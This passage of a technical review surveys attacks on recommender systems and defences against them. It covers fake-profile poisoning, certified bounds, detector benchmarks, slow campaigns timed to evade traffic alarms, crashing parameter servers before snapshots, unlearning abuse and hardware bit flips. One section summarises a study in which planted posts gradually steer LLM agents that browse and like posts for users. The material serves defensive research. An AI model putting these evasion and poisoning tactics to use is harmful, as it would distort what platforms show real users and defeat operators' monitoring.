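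Zhang and colleagues used a dataset of news clicks to compare several defences against bandwagon attacks. The table gives NDCG@20 in per cent. The detector LLM4Dec uses a language model to check users before training.

| Model and defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Rise in target's NDCG | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.055 | 1.0 |
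| with GraphRfi | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.050 | 2.3 |
| with LLM4Dec | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.025 | Not given |
| with APR | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.026 | 1.3 |
| with PamaCF | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.006 | 1.3 |
| SASRec | 6.50 | 6.34 | 0.083 | 1.0 |
| with GraphRfi | 6.35 | 6.29 | 0.067 | 1.6 |
| with LLM4Dec | 6.39 | 6.31 | 0.060 | Not given |
| with LoRec | 6.52 | 6.72 | 0.003 | 1.3 |
| with APR | 6.14 | 6.09 | 0.088 | 1.2 |

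PamaCF removed 89% of the target's gain from the attack on matrix factorisation without reducing accuracy, and LoRec removed 96% with SASRec. APR halved the gain with matrix factorisation but did not reduce it with SASRec. SASRec's accuracy without an attack also fell by about 5% under APR, but it varied by about as much between runs, so the size of that loss is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that perturbing a sequential model's parameters disrupts how it processes a user's history.

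The matrix factorisation model was far from fully trained. The researchers kept its training short because with longer training, the target's scores were too low under every defence for a useful comparison. The model reached an NDCG of 0.69% on the news dataset, compared with 4.57% in their separate test with random misclicks. A fully trained model might therefore have needed less protection. The attack is also a simple one from 2005, so LoRec's result may not hold against fake users run by language models.

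### Triple Cooperative Defense

*Towards Robust Recommender Systems via Triple Cooperative Defense* (Wang, Lian and colleagues, 2022) proposes adding data instead of removing any. Its method, TCD, trains three models to predict star ratings, all starting from the same log. Whenever two of the models agree on a missing rating, TCD adds that rating to the third model's training data.

Suppose Ben hasn't rated a film. If one model predicts 4.2 stars and another predicts 3.9, both round to 4, so TCD adds a rating of 4 to the third model's training data. If the predictions are 4.2 and 2.8, TCD adds nothing. The researchers argue that fake profiles don't match real rating patterns, so predictions based on them are less stable and the models agree on them less often. The added ratings should then strengthen the influence of real users. This may not work, because all three models learn from the same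 poisoned log and could agree on the same wrong rating.

The experiments used matrix factorisation with 3% fake users. The table shows results for average profiles, one of the five attacks tested. Hit ratios are for top-50 lists. The last two rows show accuracy for real users in the tests with randomly chosen targets.

| | No attack | Attack, no defence | Adversarial training | TCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
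| Random targets, MovieLens-100K | 2.3% | 15.8% | 17.4% | 3.4% |
| Random targets, MovieLens-1M | 0% | 23.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Unpopular targets, MovieLens-1M | 0% | 86.0% | 85.9% | 3.1% |
| Real choices, MovieLens-100K | 20.1% | 19.9% | 19.1% | 28.8% |
| Real choices, MovieLens-1M | 8.3% | 7.5% | 5.4% | 11.0% |

TCD removed most of the attack's effect, and the models rarely agreed on a wrong rating, so these errors did not undermine the defence. Adversarial training helped in only one of these three tests and lowered accuracy on both datasets. In the news test, however, APR halved the target's gain without lowering the accuracy of matrix factorisation. Training settings, including the size of the perturbation, may explain the difference.

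TCD was also much more accurate under attack than the undefended model was without one. The undefended model probably had too little data, in which case the added ratings would have improved its accuracy even without an attack. The paper reports TCD's accuracy only on poisoned logs, so its effect on accuracy with a clean log is unknown. TCD takes longer to train because the operator has to train three models on enlarged datasets. For MovieLens-1M, the researchers used only a fifth of the ratings on which the models agreed. Recommendations take no longer to serve, because any one of the three trained models can produce them.

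The attackers in these tests did not adapt their profiles to TCD. An attacker who knew about the defence might look for profiles that cause the same errors in all three models.

### A guarantee against any fake profiles

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method with a certified bound, which is a proven limit on the damage a given number of fake accounts can do, whatever ratings they give.

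PORE trains many small recommenders, each on the data of a random group of users. It then gives each user the items suggested most often by the recommenders whose groups included that user. A fake account can affect only the recommenders whose groups include it, so most recommenders are unaffected if there are few fake accounts and the groups are small.

With $n$ real users, $e$ fake ones and groups of $s$ users, the share of Ben's groups that contain no fake account is

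$$g = \binom{n-1}{s-1} \Big/ \binom{n+e-1}{s-1}$$

Suppose the site shows Ben one video and each small recommender suggests one. Without an attack, a share $a$ of his recommenders suggest bread and a share $b$ suggest its closest rival. During an attack, the recommenders from unaffected groups still vote as before. In the worst case, all the others vote for the rival. Leaving out estimation error, the theorem guarantees that bread stays if

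$$g\,a > g\,b + (1 - g)$$

On a hypothetical site with 1,000 users and groups of 50, bread has 60% of the votes from Ben's groups and cake has 10%. With five fake accounts, 78% of Ben's groups are unaffected. Bread keeps at least 47% of the votes and cake can reach at most 30%, so bread is guaranteed to stay ahead. This guarantee holds for up to eight fake accounts.

For longer lists, the theorem gives a number $r$ for each user, such that at least $r$ of the listed items stay on the list under any attack with up to $e$ fake accounts. The calculation uses the fact that each recommender has a fixed number of votes, so the affected ones can't give all their votes to every rival item. Applying the same theorem to the items a user really chose also gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The researchers report that, on three MovieLens datasets, PORE was about as accurate as an ordinary recommender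 when there was no attack.

The guarantee is for untargeted attacks, and a high $r$ doesn't necessarily stop a promotion attack. If nine of ten items are guaranteed to stay in the list, the attacker can still put a target item in the remaining place.

The formula also implies that the guarantee becomes weak on a large site. Even if the small recommenders agree perfectly, PORE can guarantee five items of a top-10 list only if more than 45% of the user's groups are free of fake accounts. The table shows the consequences for a site with a million users.

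| Users per group | Most fake accounts the guarantee could cover | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | About 4,000 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | About 790 | 0.08% |
| 10,000 | About 80 | 0.008% |

These are best cases, since real recommenders disagree. A group of 200 people is also only 0.02% of the site, and their data would cover little of a large catalogue. With groups of 10,000, each recommender would have more data, but an attacker's 500 accounts (0.05% of the total) would far exceed the number the guarantee covers.

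PORE also requires a lot of computation. It estimates the vote shares from a random sample of groups, and needs many groups per user for reliable estimates. To give each user 1,000 votes, the operator would have to process the equivalent of 1,000 copies of the whole log, whatever the group size, though many machines could share the work. Calculating $r$ also requires a log without fake users, which an operator cannot easily obtain.

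Even when the guarantee doesn't hold, an attack may be impossible in practice, because the proof assumes a single fake account gives the attacker complete control of every recommender trained on its data. Real attacks have much weaker effects.

Few other methods offer guarantees. In a survey of papers up to 2025, Zhang and colleagues describe one such method for factorisation machines, which extend matrix factorisation to use many kinds of features. It limits how much a prediction can change when an attacker alters a given number of input features. Unlike PORE, it does not limit the effect of added accounts.

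### How the test affects the ranking of defences

Researchers have built shared software libraries to make comparisons fairer. ShillingREC, presented in *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), runs common attacks on common recommenders under the same conditions. *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) presents a library that also includes detectors. Such libraries are needed because papers often use different datasets. The survey by Zhang and colleagues found more than 50 datasets in the robustness literature, nearly half of them used in only one paper.

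RecAD's tests include six detectors and five attacks. The table shows how five of the detectors performed against AIA, an attack that uses a neural network to design fake profiles and needs only 20% of the data. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are fake. The share of fake users in each test follows from the published precision and recall. The last column applies the same error rates to a site where 1% of users are fake.

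| Detector | Fake users in the test | Fake users caught | Precision in the test | Precision with 1% fake users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesDetector | 39% | 91% | 92% | 15% |
| CoDetector | 39% | 85% | 80% | 6% |
| DegreeSAD | 39% | 63% | 72% | 4% |
| FAP | 5% | 18% | 53% | 19% |
| PCASelectUser | 5% | 3% | 10% | 2% |

The top three detectors learn from labelled examples, and the share of fake users in their tests was about eight times that in the tests of FAP and PCASelectUser. BayesDetector's precision therefore looks much better than FAP's, but if 1% of users were fake, its precision would be slightly worse. BayesDetector would still catch five times as many fake accounts as FAP, so the better choice depends on how much harm it does to wrongly flag a real user. The sixth detector, SemiSAD, caught no fake users.

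Detection rates also depend on the type of attack. Against segment profiles, which give high ratings to items similar to the target, FAP caught 97% of fake users, more than any other detector. But some of the published figures for FAP are inconsistent with one another, so this result needs checking.

The ranking of attacks also depends on the dataset and the length of the recommendation list. In RecAD's tests on Amazon game data, the Legup attack had the highest top-10 hit ratio, at 18.5% compared with 4.4% for AIA. In top-50 lists, AIA's hit ratio was 42.8% and Legup's was 22.9%. On Yelp, Legup lowered the target's top-50 hit ratio from 3.75% to 1.62%, so a defence tested against it there would have had no promotion to prevent.

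The results for average profiles differ even more. In the TCD experiments on MovieLens-1M, these profiles put unpopular films into 86% of top-50 lists. In RecAD's tests on a version of the same dataset, they lowered the target's hit ratio from 2.97% to 1.67%. A defence that removed almost all of the effect in the TCD experiments could therefore appear useless in RecAD. Results can also vary this way with the type of recommender. Cheng and colleagues note that attackers with detailed knowledge do well against user-based collaborative filtering, while item-based methods tend to be more robust.

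Random variation may also affect the rankings. On MovieLens-1M, Legup had the highest top-10 hit ratio of any attack before Wang and colleagues applied PCASelectUser, and the lowest afterwards. In the detector tests, PCASelectUser caught only about 6% of Legup's fake users. Removing so few accounts seems unlikely to explain such a large drop. Repeated training runs would show how much of it was due to chance.

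## Repeated attacks on a model that keeps retraining

Most attack experiments end after one round of training. A deployed recommender trains again the next night or the next hour, on a log that may contain the old false clicks, new ones, and real clicks that the false ones prompted. Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) observe in *CoSimRec* that robustness tests have largely measured one-off changes in an item's rank. Experiments that follow an attack through many rounds of retraining appear to be rare, so it is easier to calculate how long planted data affect a model than to find a published measurement.

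### How long planted data stay

Suppose the video site logs a million genuine interactions a day, and an attacker adds 10,000 false ones a day for five days. The false share of the training data depends on what the operator does with old data. The operator might train on the past year, on the last seven days, or on everything, with each day's data given 0.8 times the weight of the following day's.

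On the fifth day, the seven-day window holds 50,000 false interactions out of 7,050,000, or 0.71%. With decaying weights, the false interactions count as 10,000 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41), or about 33,600. The genuine ones count as 1,000,000/(1 − 0.8), or five million, so the false share is 0.67%.

| | One year of data | Seven-day window | Decay of 0.8 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last attack day | 0.014% | 0.71% | 0.67% |
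| 3 days later | 0.014% | 0.57% | 0.34% |
| 7 days later | 0.014% | 0 | 0.14% |
| 14 days later | 0.014% | 0 | 0.03% |

Training on a year of data dilutes the attack most but also retains it longest. The window contains no attack data seven days after the last attack day. Under decay, the planted data lose half their weight in about three days, but that weight never quite reaches zero. Incremental training resembles decay because, in the analysis by Yoo and colleagues, each update shrinks the influence of older periods by a constant factor.

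Retraining only on recent data removes the effects of an attack quickly, but it also loses genuine patterns. Hentschel, Haas and Tian (2018), in *Temporally-Biased Sampling for Online Model Management*, recommend retraining on a sample in which data become steadily rarer with age, because a sliding window drops older data completely. They cite Twitter data in which a sliding window missed almost a quarter of the top influencers because they had temporarily stopped tweeting.

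The table describes the data, but the attack's effect may last longer in the model. When each new model starts from the parameters of the last one, an item's vector changes only if the item appears in training. If hardly anyone clicks on an obscure video after the attack, and the system rarely samples it as a non-click, its vector stays roughly where the fake accounts left it.

### Why the share understates the effect

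An attacker can concentrate false clicks on one video, so even when only 0.71% of all interactions are false, they can make up a large share of that video's views. Suppose one false interaction in 20 is on the target video and the rest are on filler items. The target then gets 500 false views a day on top of, say, 100 genuine ones. On the fifth day of the attack, 2,500 of the target's 3,200 views in the seven-day window are false, or 78%. In a year of data, the figure is 6%.

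Under decay, false views make up 77% of the target item's data on the fifth day. A week later they still make up 41%, though they are only 0.14% of the whole log. An attack on an obscure item therefore fades more slowly than the three-day half-life suggests.

The effect also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of fake profiles. Li and colleagues attacked LightGCN, a recommender that passes information along the links between users and items, with bandwagon profiles that promoted one rarely watched film. The table shows results for a small MovieLens dataset after one round of training.

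| Fake profiles | Places gained by the film | Attack success rate, top 20 | NDCG@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 1,253 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 1,375 | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 1,418 | 97.0% | 2.8% |

In the 5% attack, the film climbed more than 1,200 places but did not reach the top 20, so an operator who counted recommendations would have seen no change. If those profiles stayed in the log, later attacks would add to them. A 20% attack is 400 times the size of the 0.05% attacks that Mao and colleagues studied. The attack size needed to push the film into the top 20 will differ between datasets and models.

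### Many small attacks or one large one

An attacker with 50,000 false interactions can use them all at once or spread them out. The table compares three schedules on the same site.

| Schedule | Share of one day's log | Peak in seven-day window | Days with false data in the window | Peak under decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 on one day | 4.8% | 0.71% | 7 | 0.99% |
| 10,000 a day for 5 days | 0.99% | 0.71% | 11 | 0.67% |
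| 1,000 a day for 50 days | 0.10% | 0.10% | 56 | 0.10% |

Each false view stays in the training window for seven days on any schedule, so spreading the views out lowers the peak and lengthens the attack. At 1,000 a day, false views still make up a third of the target's data for over six weeks. That may be enough to promote an obscure video, and it is much harder to notice than a day on which one interaction in 21 is false. The slow schedule fails if the item needs a larger push than 1,000 false views a day can provide. If the window covers a year, the schedule hardly matters because all 50,000 false views accumulate either way.

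### When real users click on the promoted item

Once the target appears in real users' lists, some of them will click on it, and those clicks enter the next round of training. Let $w_t$ be the weight of the extra evidence for the target on day $t$ after the attack ends. If each unit of that weight attracts $b$ additional genuine clicks a day, then under the decay rule

$$w_{t+1} = (0.8 + b)\,w_t$$

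The evidence halves in 3.1 days when $b = 0$ and in 6.6 days when $b = 0.1$. At $b = 0.2$, genuine clicks exactly replace the fading false ones, so the effect persists. Above that value the effect grows, but not indefinitely, because any item's audience is finite. If users scroll past the target, the effect fades faster than the decay rate alone would predict.

This also means that removing the fake accounts doesn't undo all their effects. The genuine clicks stay in the log, although some people may have clicked only because the site showed them the video.

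The main experiment in *CoSimRec* simulates such a loop with 200 accounts, 1,000 items and 30 steps. At each step, coordinated accounts act on 40 target items, the recommender updates its scores, and the ordinary users each receive ten recommendations and respond. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in the target items' share of ordinary users' recommendations, compared with a matched run without an attack.

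| Data | Random recommendations | Ranking by popularity | Ranking by popularity, taste and other signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.0 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| Films | 0.0 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Music | 0.0 | 47.0 | 39.4 |

About 1,100 false interactions gave the targets nearly half of all the places on the music data. Random recommendations, which ignore behaviour, gave them nothing. The simulated population is tiny, though, and on the music data the effect shrank when the researchers added users without adding false clicks. The measure adds up exposure over all 30 steps, so it doesn't separate the contribution of genuine clicks or show how long the targets would have kept being recommended once the false clicks stopped.

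Popularity ranking responds to every click immediately. Li and colleagues also ran the loop with LightGCN, retraining it during the simulation, and promoted nine films from a larger MovieLens dataset one at a time. With fake profiles at up to 15%, the promoted film gained essentially nothing. At 25%, its share of all recommendation places rose by about 3.5 percentage points. If the lists had ten places, as in the main experiment, that gain put the film in about 35% of the lists.

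### The Like Trap

An attacker may not need to return at all. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, planted posts once on a simulated social platform and watched their effect build over 400 rounds. Each victim was a language-model agent that browsed and liked posts on behalf of a person. The platform scored posts by

$$s(u,p) = \text{sim}(u,p)\,\left(1 + \text{average similarity of } p \text{ to the last five liked posts}\right)$$

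where $\text{sim}(u,p)$ is the cosine similarity between a user's profile and a post. In each round it took the 100 highest-scored posts and showed the agent ten of them at random.

The attack used 200 posts in five stages of 40. Stage 1 closely matched the user's profile, and each later stage moved further away from it while staying similar to the stage before. All the posts were on the platform from the start, but the later ones scored too low to appear until the agent had liked earlier ones.

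Suppose the hundredth-best ordinary post has a similarity of 0.80 to the profile and a stage-5 post has 0.68. Before the agent likes anything, the ordinary post ranks higher. If the agent's last five likes are all stage-4 posts, then under the paper's assumptions the ordinary post has a similarity of about 0.58 to them and scores 0.80 × 1.58, or 1.26. The stage-5 post overtakes it if its own similarity to the liked posts is above 0.86. Without the intermediate stages, nothing in the agent's history would be that close to the stage-5 post. Under the same formula, no planted post with a profile similarity below about 0.59 could overtake this ordinary post in this way.

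Xing and colleagues tested six language models with 50 user profiles each. The stages appeared in the intended order. On average, stage-5 posts first filled five of the ten places between rounds 179 and 247, depending on the model. The attack worked even with GPT-5.4-nano, which liked the planted posts about as often as ordinary ones.

However, "half the feed" describes only one round. If only 20 of the 100 candidates were stage-5 posts, a random draw of ten would include at least five of them about once in 40 rounds. The staging also mattered less than the theory suggests. When the researchers planted only final-stage posts, 40 of the 50 agents still saw at least one, compared with all 50 when the researchers also planted posts from earlier stages.

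Another cause may be that the simulation removed every post an agent had liked and started with only 2,000 ordinary posts. An agent that likes 12% of what it sees uses up about 240 posts in 200 rounds, including many of the closest matches to its profile, which alone would let weaker matches in. A real platform constantly receives new posts. The like history still seems to contribute, since the later stages arrived sooner when the researchers gave it more weight.

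No model retrains in this experiment. The loop runs entirely through the list of recent likes, so the platform's regular retraining would neither start nor stop the attack. Deleting the planted posts and clearing five likes per user would stop it.

### Telling a trend from a campaign

A detector that searches for coordinated groups can mistake a sudden trend, such as a rush for torches after a storm warning, for an attack. Li and colleagues name civic mobilisation, fan activity and emergency response as legitimate reasons for people to act together. In their simulation, lowering the scores of items with synchronised activity reduced the targets' exposure on all three datasets, but the simulation used a signal that identified synchronised activity without error. They recommend that when operators see such signals, they add friction or review the activity before suppressing anything automatically.

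A slow campaign can look like a trend. Suppose an alarm goes off when an item's traffic is 50% above its average for the previous 30 days, and an attacker raises the traffic by 2% a day. The attacker's earlier clicks raise the average, so traffic never gets more than about 34% above it. The alarm never goes off, although traffic has grown sevenfold after 100 days.

False clicks also distort the usual test for staleness, which compares a retrained model with an older one on the newest data. If 1% of the newest interactions are false, and the retrained model predicts 90% of those while the old model predicts none, the retrained model gains 0.9 percentage points in hit ratio from false clicks alone. The operator may conclude that tastes are changing and retrain more often, which lets the next false clicks take effect sooner.

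Research on data streams in general has found the same weakness. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) notes that most methods for detecting drift assume that changes in the data are unrelated to the deployed model, so an attacker can manipulate the detector too. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes planted data that make a model adapt to a real change too slowly, too strongly or in the wrong direction. An attacker can plant such data during a real change. During the storm, for example, a seller could add false clicks that link an unrelated product to torches.

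Click counts alone cannot show whether a rise in clicks is a real trend or an attack. An operator can check for outside causes, such as news or a price cut, and can show the item to a random sample of long-standing accounts. If those users click on it much less often than users in the log did, the demand probably isn't genuine. Mistaking an attack for a trend promotes the attacker's item, while the opposite mistake discards the newest data when the model needs it to adapt to a real change in demand.

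### Going back to an earlier model

In their 2024 survey of poisoning attacks, Wang and colleagues point out that planted data do more damage the longer they go unnoticed. The delay also affects how much planted data is left to remove. In the five-day example, an operator who trains on the last seven days of data and discovers the attack two weeks after it ended will find none of it left in the training data, while an operator who trains on a year of data will still have all 50,000 false interactions to remove.

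The fastest repair is to roll back to a model saved before the attack. This removes the attack's effect on the parameters, but also everything the model has since learned from genuine data. At the rate ads turn over in Meta's advertising system, a model from six days ago could not have learned about roughly half of the current ads.

To roll back a model, the operator also has to know when the attack began, which is hard to establish for a slow campaign. Sites often store popularity counts and users' recent histories outside the model, so a rollback doesn't remove the false clicks from them. The operator has to clean these separately, along with the log, or the next training run will use the false clicks again.

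### Removing the false data

Retraining from scratch on a cleaned log gives the most reliable result, provided the operator has found all the fake accounts. Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that, in machine learning generally, any poison the operator has missed will affect the new model too. In the worked example, a detector that catches 95% of the false data leaves 125 false views of the target beside 700 genuine ones in the seven-day window, which reduces the false share of the target's views from 78% to 15%.

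*ERASE* (Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter, 2026) reports interviews with senior team leaders at European companies whose recommenders serve millions of users. At these companies, deletions take effect only at the next weekly or monthly retraining, which can itself take up to a day.

Machine unlearning is meant to avoid this wait. It adjusts a trained model to behave as if certain data had never been in its log, without retraining it from scratch. *ERASE* is a benchmark for such methods. In its spam tests, false interactions equal to 1% of the training data promote chosen items, and each method removes them in batches of 256 fake users. The table shows the difference in accuracy (NDCG@20) between the resulting model and one retrained without the spam, for four of the seven methods.

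| Method | Shopping baskets, Dunnhumby | Shopping baskets, TaFeng | Shopping clicks | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIF (made for recommenders) | +5% | −1% | 0% | −5% |
| Fanchuan (general) | +10% | −7% | −23% | −17% |
| Kookmin (general) | +5% | −2% | −21% | −35% |
| Seif (general) | +3% | −12% | −100% | −23% |

The general-purpose methods often got worse as requests accumulated, and in one case the model became useless. This matters for repeated attacks because the operator would have to unlearn again and again. SCIF was the most consistent. However, a promotion attack barely changes average accuracy, so a method that removed nothing could also score close to zero on this measure.

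In *Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation*, Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues (2026) attacked a generative recommender, which represents items by short codes, with bandwagon profiles at 1%. They then removed the fake users' influence and compared how often the promoted item appeared in top-10 lists with how often it appeared under a retrained model. The table gives the average difference in percentage points.

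| | Beauty | Sports | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Further training on genuine data | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| SCIF | 1.31 | 0.47 | 1.23 |
| Unlearning with repair on genuine data | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| The paper's method, NAU | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Never recommending the item | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

SCIF, the steadiest method in the accuracy test, left the item further from its proper level than doing nothing did. Further training on genuine data helped a little in one case and hurt in the other two, so an operator can't rely on ordinary fine-tuning to undo an attack.

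The last row follows from the retrained model's rates. NAU's results almost match that row, which suggests that the method suppresses the promoted item nearly completely instead of restoring it to its proper place. This does no harm if the product is worthless, but an attacker could clumsily promote a competitor's product in the hope that the clean-up would suppress it.

NAU's main contribution is a term in the training loss that protects items similar to the one being unlearned. Products that share part of a code also share part of their score, so lowering one product's score can lower the scores of similar products. On the beauty data, unlearning with repair kept 97% of the retrained model's accuracy overall, but only 87% for items whose code began with the same number as the target's. With NAU's added term, accuracy for those items rose to 108% of the retrained model's, and overall accuracy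 was unchanged. In a related test, NAU took about four seconds, compared with almost five hours for retraining.

Both studies give the unlearning method a complete list of the fake users, which a real operator wouldn't have. In *MUBox* (2025), which tested image classifiers, the success of unlearning also varied a lot with the type and setting of the poisoning.

Attackers can target unlearning itself. *Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that users can plant data designed to be slow to remove, then ask the operator to delete it. The attack uses up the operator's computing time even if it never changes a prediction, much as a flood of requests ties up a server.

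## Server failures, corrupted parameters and loss of service

On 17 February 2026, a fault in YouTube's recommendation system made videos disappear from its home page and apps. A recommender can fail in this way without any false clicks in its log. The outage tracker Downdetector received more than 320,000 reports from the United States at the peak, according to The Indian Express's *YouTube restores service after brief streaming disruption*. YouTube still had the videos and could play them, and FOX 13's *Is YouTube, YouTubeTV down?* reported that some people kept watching through their subscriptions.

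### Monolith's failure calculation

Large recommenders divide their embedding tables among many machines, called parameter servers. Monolith, the ByteDance system that refreshes its serving machines about once a minute, saves a snapshot of its training servers only once a day. If one of these servers fails, the system restores it from the last snapshot and loses all updates made to that server since then.

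Liu and colleagues expected to need more frequent snapshots but found almost no loss of quality with daily ones. They explain this with a calculation for 1,000 servers, each with a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, and 15 million daily users:

$$1{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 0.1 \text{ failures a day}, \qquad \frac{15{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000} = 15{,}000 \text{ users per server}$$

About once every ten days, a server failure causes 15,000 users to lose up to a day of updates. Each failure affects 0.1% of daily users, and the paper's figure of 0.01% is the average per day. A server that fails at a random moment loses half a day of updates on average.

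The calculation leaves out items. If the same servers also hold the item vectors, one video in a thousand reverts to its earlier vector, and a video uploaded that morning loses its vector altogether. This affects everyone who might have seen the video, not only the 15,000 users.

Liu and colleagues also assume that users are evenly spread across servers and that servers fail at random. If failures are independent, two servers fail on the same day only about once in seven months. But servers that share a power supply can fail together. In January 2026, a winter storm cut power to an Oracle data centre and disrupted tens of thousands of the servers that run TikTok in the United States. Full recovery took six days, according to TechRadar's *Recent TikTok outage was due to an Oracle data center going down*. If all 1,000 servers in the calculation failed at once, all 15 million users could lose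 a day of updates.

At the assumed rate, a particular server fails by chance about once in 27 years. An attacker could choose which server to crash and, by crashing it just before every snapshot, repeatedly undo a day's learning for the same users. The best target would be a server with very active users or popular items. Maeng, Bharuka and colleagues (2020) found in *CPR* that frequently used rows of an embedding table receive larger updates, so losing them does more harm.

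### The cost of frequent snapshots

Maeng and colleagues studied recommender training at Facebook, where jobs that failed ran for an average of 14 to 30 hours between failures. Saving snapshots and recovering from failures took up 12% of training time on average. If saving takes time $O$ and failures are $T$ apart, the interval that wastes the least time is

$$\sqrt{2\,O\,T}$$

If each snapshot takes five minutes to save and failures occur every 20 hours, the best interval between snapshots is about 110 minutes. Saving then takes 4.6% of the time, and repeating lost work takes another 4.6%.

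This formula applies when every machine goes back to the last snapshot after a failure. Monolith restores only the failed server, so the other machines don't repeat any work, but the restored vectors no longer match the rest of the model. In one of Maeng and colleagues' tests, a model repaired this way never became as accurate as one trained without failures. More passes through the same data didn't help, because the model overfitted. Monolith is probably less vulnerable because new clicks keep retraining the restored vectors.

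The researchers' own system, CPR, also restores only the failed server but saves the most-used rows more often. In an emulation of a production cluster, it reduced the overhead from over 8% to less than 0.7%, and accuracy fell by at most 0.017%.

### Broken data feeds

A technical fault can also corrupt the log a model learns from. Suppose the program that records clicks stops for an hour, while the one that records recommendations keeps running. Every recommendation in that hour becomes a negative example. On a site with steady traffic and a 4% click rate, the rate for the whole day falls only to 3.83%, which could look like normal variation. But a model that trains online receives only negative examples for that hour and learns to predict that users won't click.

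Incorrect counts can distort a model's output in a similar way. During the January outage, some TikTok creators saw zero views or likes on their videos. A model that used those counts as features would have treated popular videos as unseen.

Meta (2024) describes systems for its advertising recommenders that watch for abnormal features and labels. They automatically keep abnormal features out of production and stop models from training on affected data. Meta says these systems have contained problems with missing and corrupted features, but gives no rate of false alarms. A false alarm could exclude valid data, because a real change in demand, such as a rush for torches after a storm warning, also looks abnormal.

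### A wrong bit in a stored parameter

A hardware fault can flip one bit of a stored parameter from 0 to 1 or back. In the common 32-bit format, one bit holds a number's sign, eight hold its exponent and 23 hold its digits. The first number in the bread video's vector was 0.9. Flipping the last of the 23 digit bits changes it by less than a ten-millionth, but flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into about 3 × 10³⁸.

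With that value, the bread video would outrank every other video for Ana, Ben and Carla, even though Carla prefers motorbikes. The same flip in Ben's vector would affect only Ben's scores. In a neural recommender, the layers that combine the vectors process every request, so a wrong bit in those layers can affect all users and all items.

In *PVF*, Jiao, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured this difference at Meta. The parameter vulnerability factor (PVF) is the probability that corrupting a parameter makes a correct output wrong. They trained DLRM, Meta's open-source recommender, to predict ad clicks on Criteo data. In each trial, they flipped random bits in one part of the model and checked a prediction. They ran a million trials for each PVF estimate.

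| Part of the model | One flipped bit | 128 flipped bits | 128 pairs of adjacent bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding tables | Under 0.0001% in most tables | Under 0.0001% | Under 0.0001% |
| Lower shared layers | Not stated | 10% | 30% |
| Upper shared layers | 0.4% | 40% | 50% |

With a million trials, a figure under 0.0001% means that no prediction changed from right to wrong. Each request uses only a few rows of an embedding table, so it usually misses the damaged one. Small tables were more vulnerable because a request was more likely to use the row with the flipped bit.

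Most random bit flips would land in the embedding tables, which can hold over 99% of a recommender's parameters, according to Meta (2026). The tested model had roughly 540 million parameters in its tables and fewer than half a million in its shared layers. If every bit is equally likely to flip, about one flip in 1,100 lands in a shared layer. Because the shared layers are so small, protecting them would take little extra memory.

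The 0.4% figure is an average over many different bit flips. Flips in the lowest digit bits never changed a prediction, and the highest exponent bit was the most vulnerable. An operator would therefore probably see no effect from most flips and serious damage from a few, rather than four wrong predictions per thousand from each one.

The measure may also understate the danger of a damaged item vector, because it counts single click predictions, whereas a top-K list compares many items. A video with an enormous score could enter every list where it is a candidate. Jiao and colleagues also report that on Meta's own AI chip, bit flips in table rows, or in the indices that select rows, can produce invalid numbers or wrong outputs, in some cases with high probability. They caution that random flips may not match real hardware errors.

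*Evaluating and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Recommendation Systems Against Hardware Errors*, an earlier study by Ma, Jiao and colleagues (2023), tested five recommenders at much higher error rates. For most of them, AUC fell noticeably once more than one bit in a million was wrong (about 590 bits in the larger models). At error rates above one in a thousand, most models did no better than chance. When only the embedding tables had errors, large losses began at about one in a thousand.

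The researchers tested two remedies separately. One limited the values that pass between layers to the range from −6 to 6, and the other protected only the sign and exponent bits of each parameter. In most tests, each remedy raised AUC by 0.05 to 0.3, and limiting the values generally worked better. The limit turns a value of 10³⁸ into 6, which is still wrong but no longer overwhelms the other values.

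### Finding silent errors

Chips can also miscalculate from correct parameters without reporting an error. Meta (2025) puts the rate of such silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the bit flips that engineers used to worry about. It doesn't give a time period for either rate.

During training, one invalid number can spread through the calculations until the whole cluster stops. A wrong but plausible number is harder to notice because training seems normal, and the effects can take weeks or months to show. Restoring an earlier snapshot doesn't help for long if the faulty chip that produced the error is still in use.

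Meta tests all its machines during maintenance every 45 to 60 days. It also runs tests alongside normal work. These last seconds or less and cover all the machines within days. A separate tool uses patterns in software errors to look for faulty processor cores, and Meta reports that this tool does 41% better than the testing methods.

Checksums can catch some errors as they happen. *Efficient Soft-Error Detection for Low-precision Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (2021) presents a way to detect errors in matrix multiplications and embedding lookups. For lookups, the system stores the sum of each table row beside it. The bread video's row, (0.9, 0.0), has a sum of 0.9, so if an error changes the first number to 3 × 10³⁸, the row no longer matches its stored sum. Ma and colleagues cite a detection rate of 99% for the method, with 10% false alarms and up to 26% more computation. The system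 usually responds to an alarm by repeating the calculation, but this can't correct a wrong number in memory. In that case, it has to reload the row from a good copy.

Dr. DNA, a detector described in a post by Meta (2024), looks for unusual patterns in a network's internal values. It caught 95% of errors on average and added less than 2.5% to response times. The tests covered image and generative models, so they don't show how well it would work on a recommender.

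### Intruders in the training pipeline

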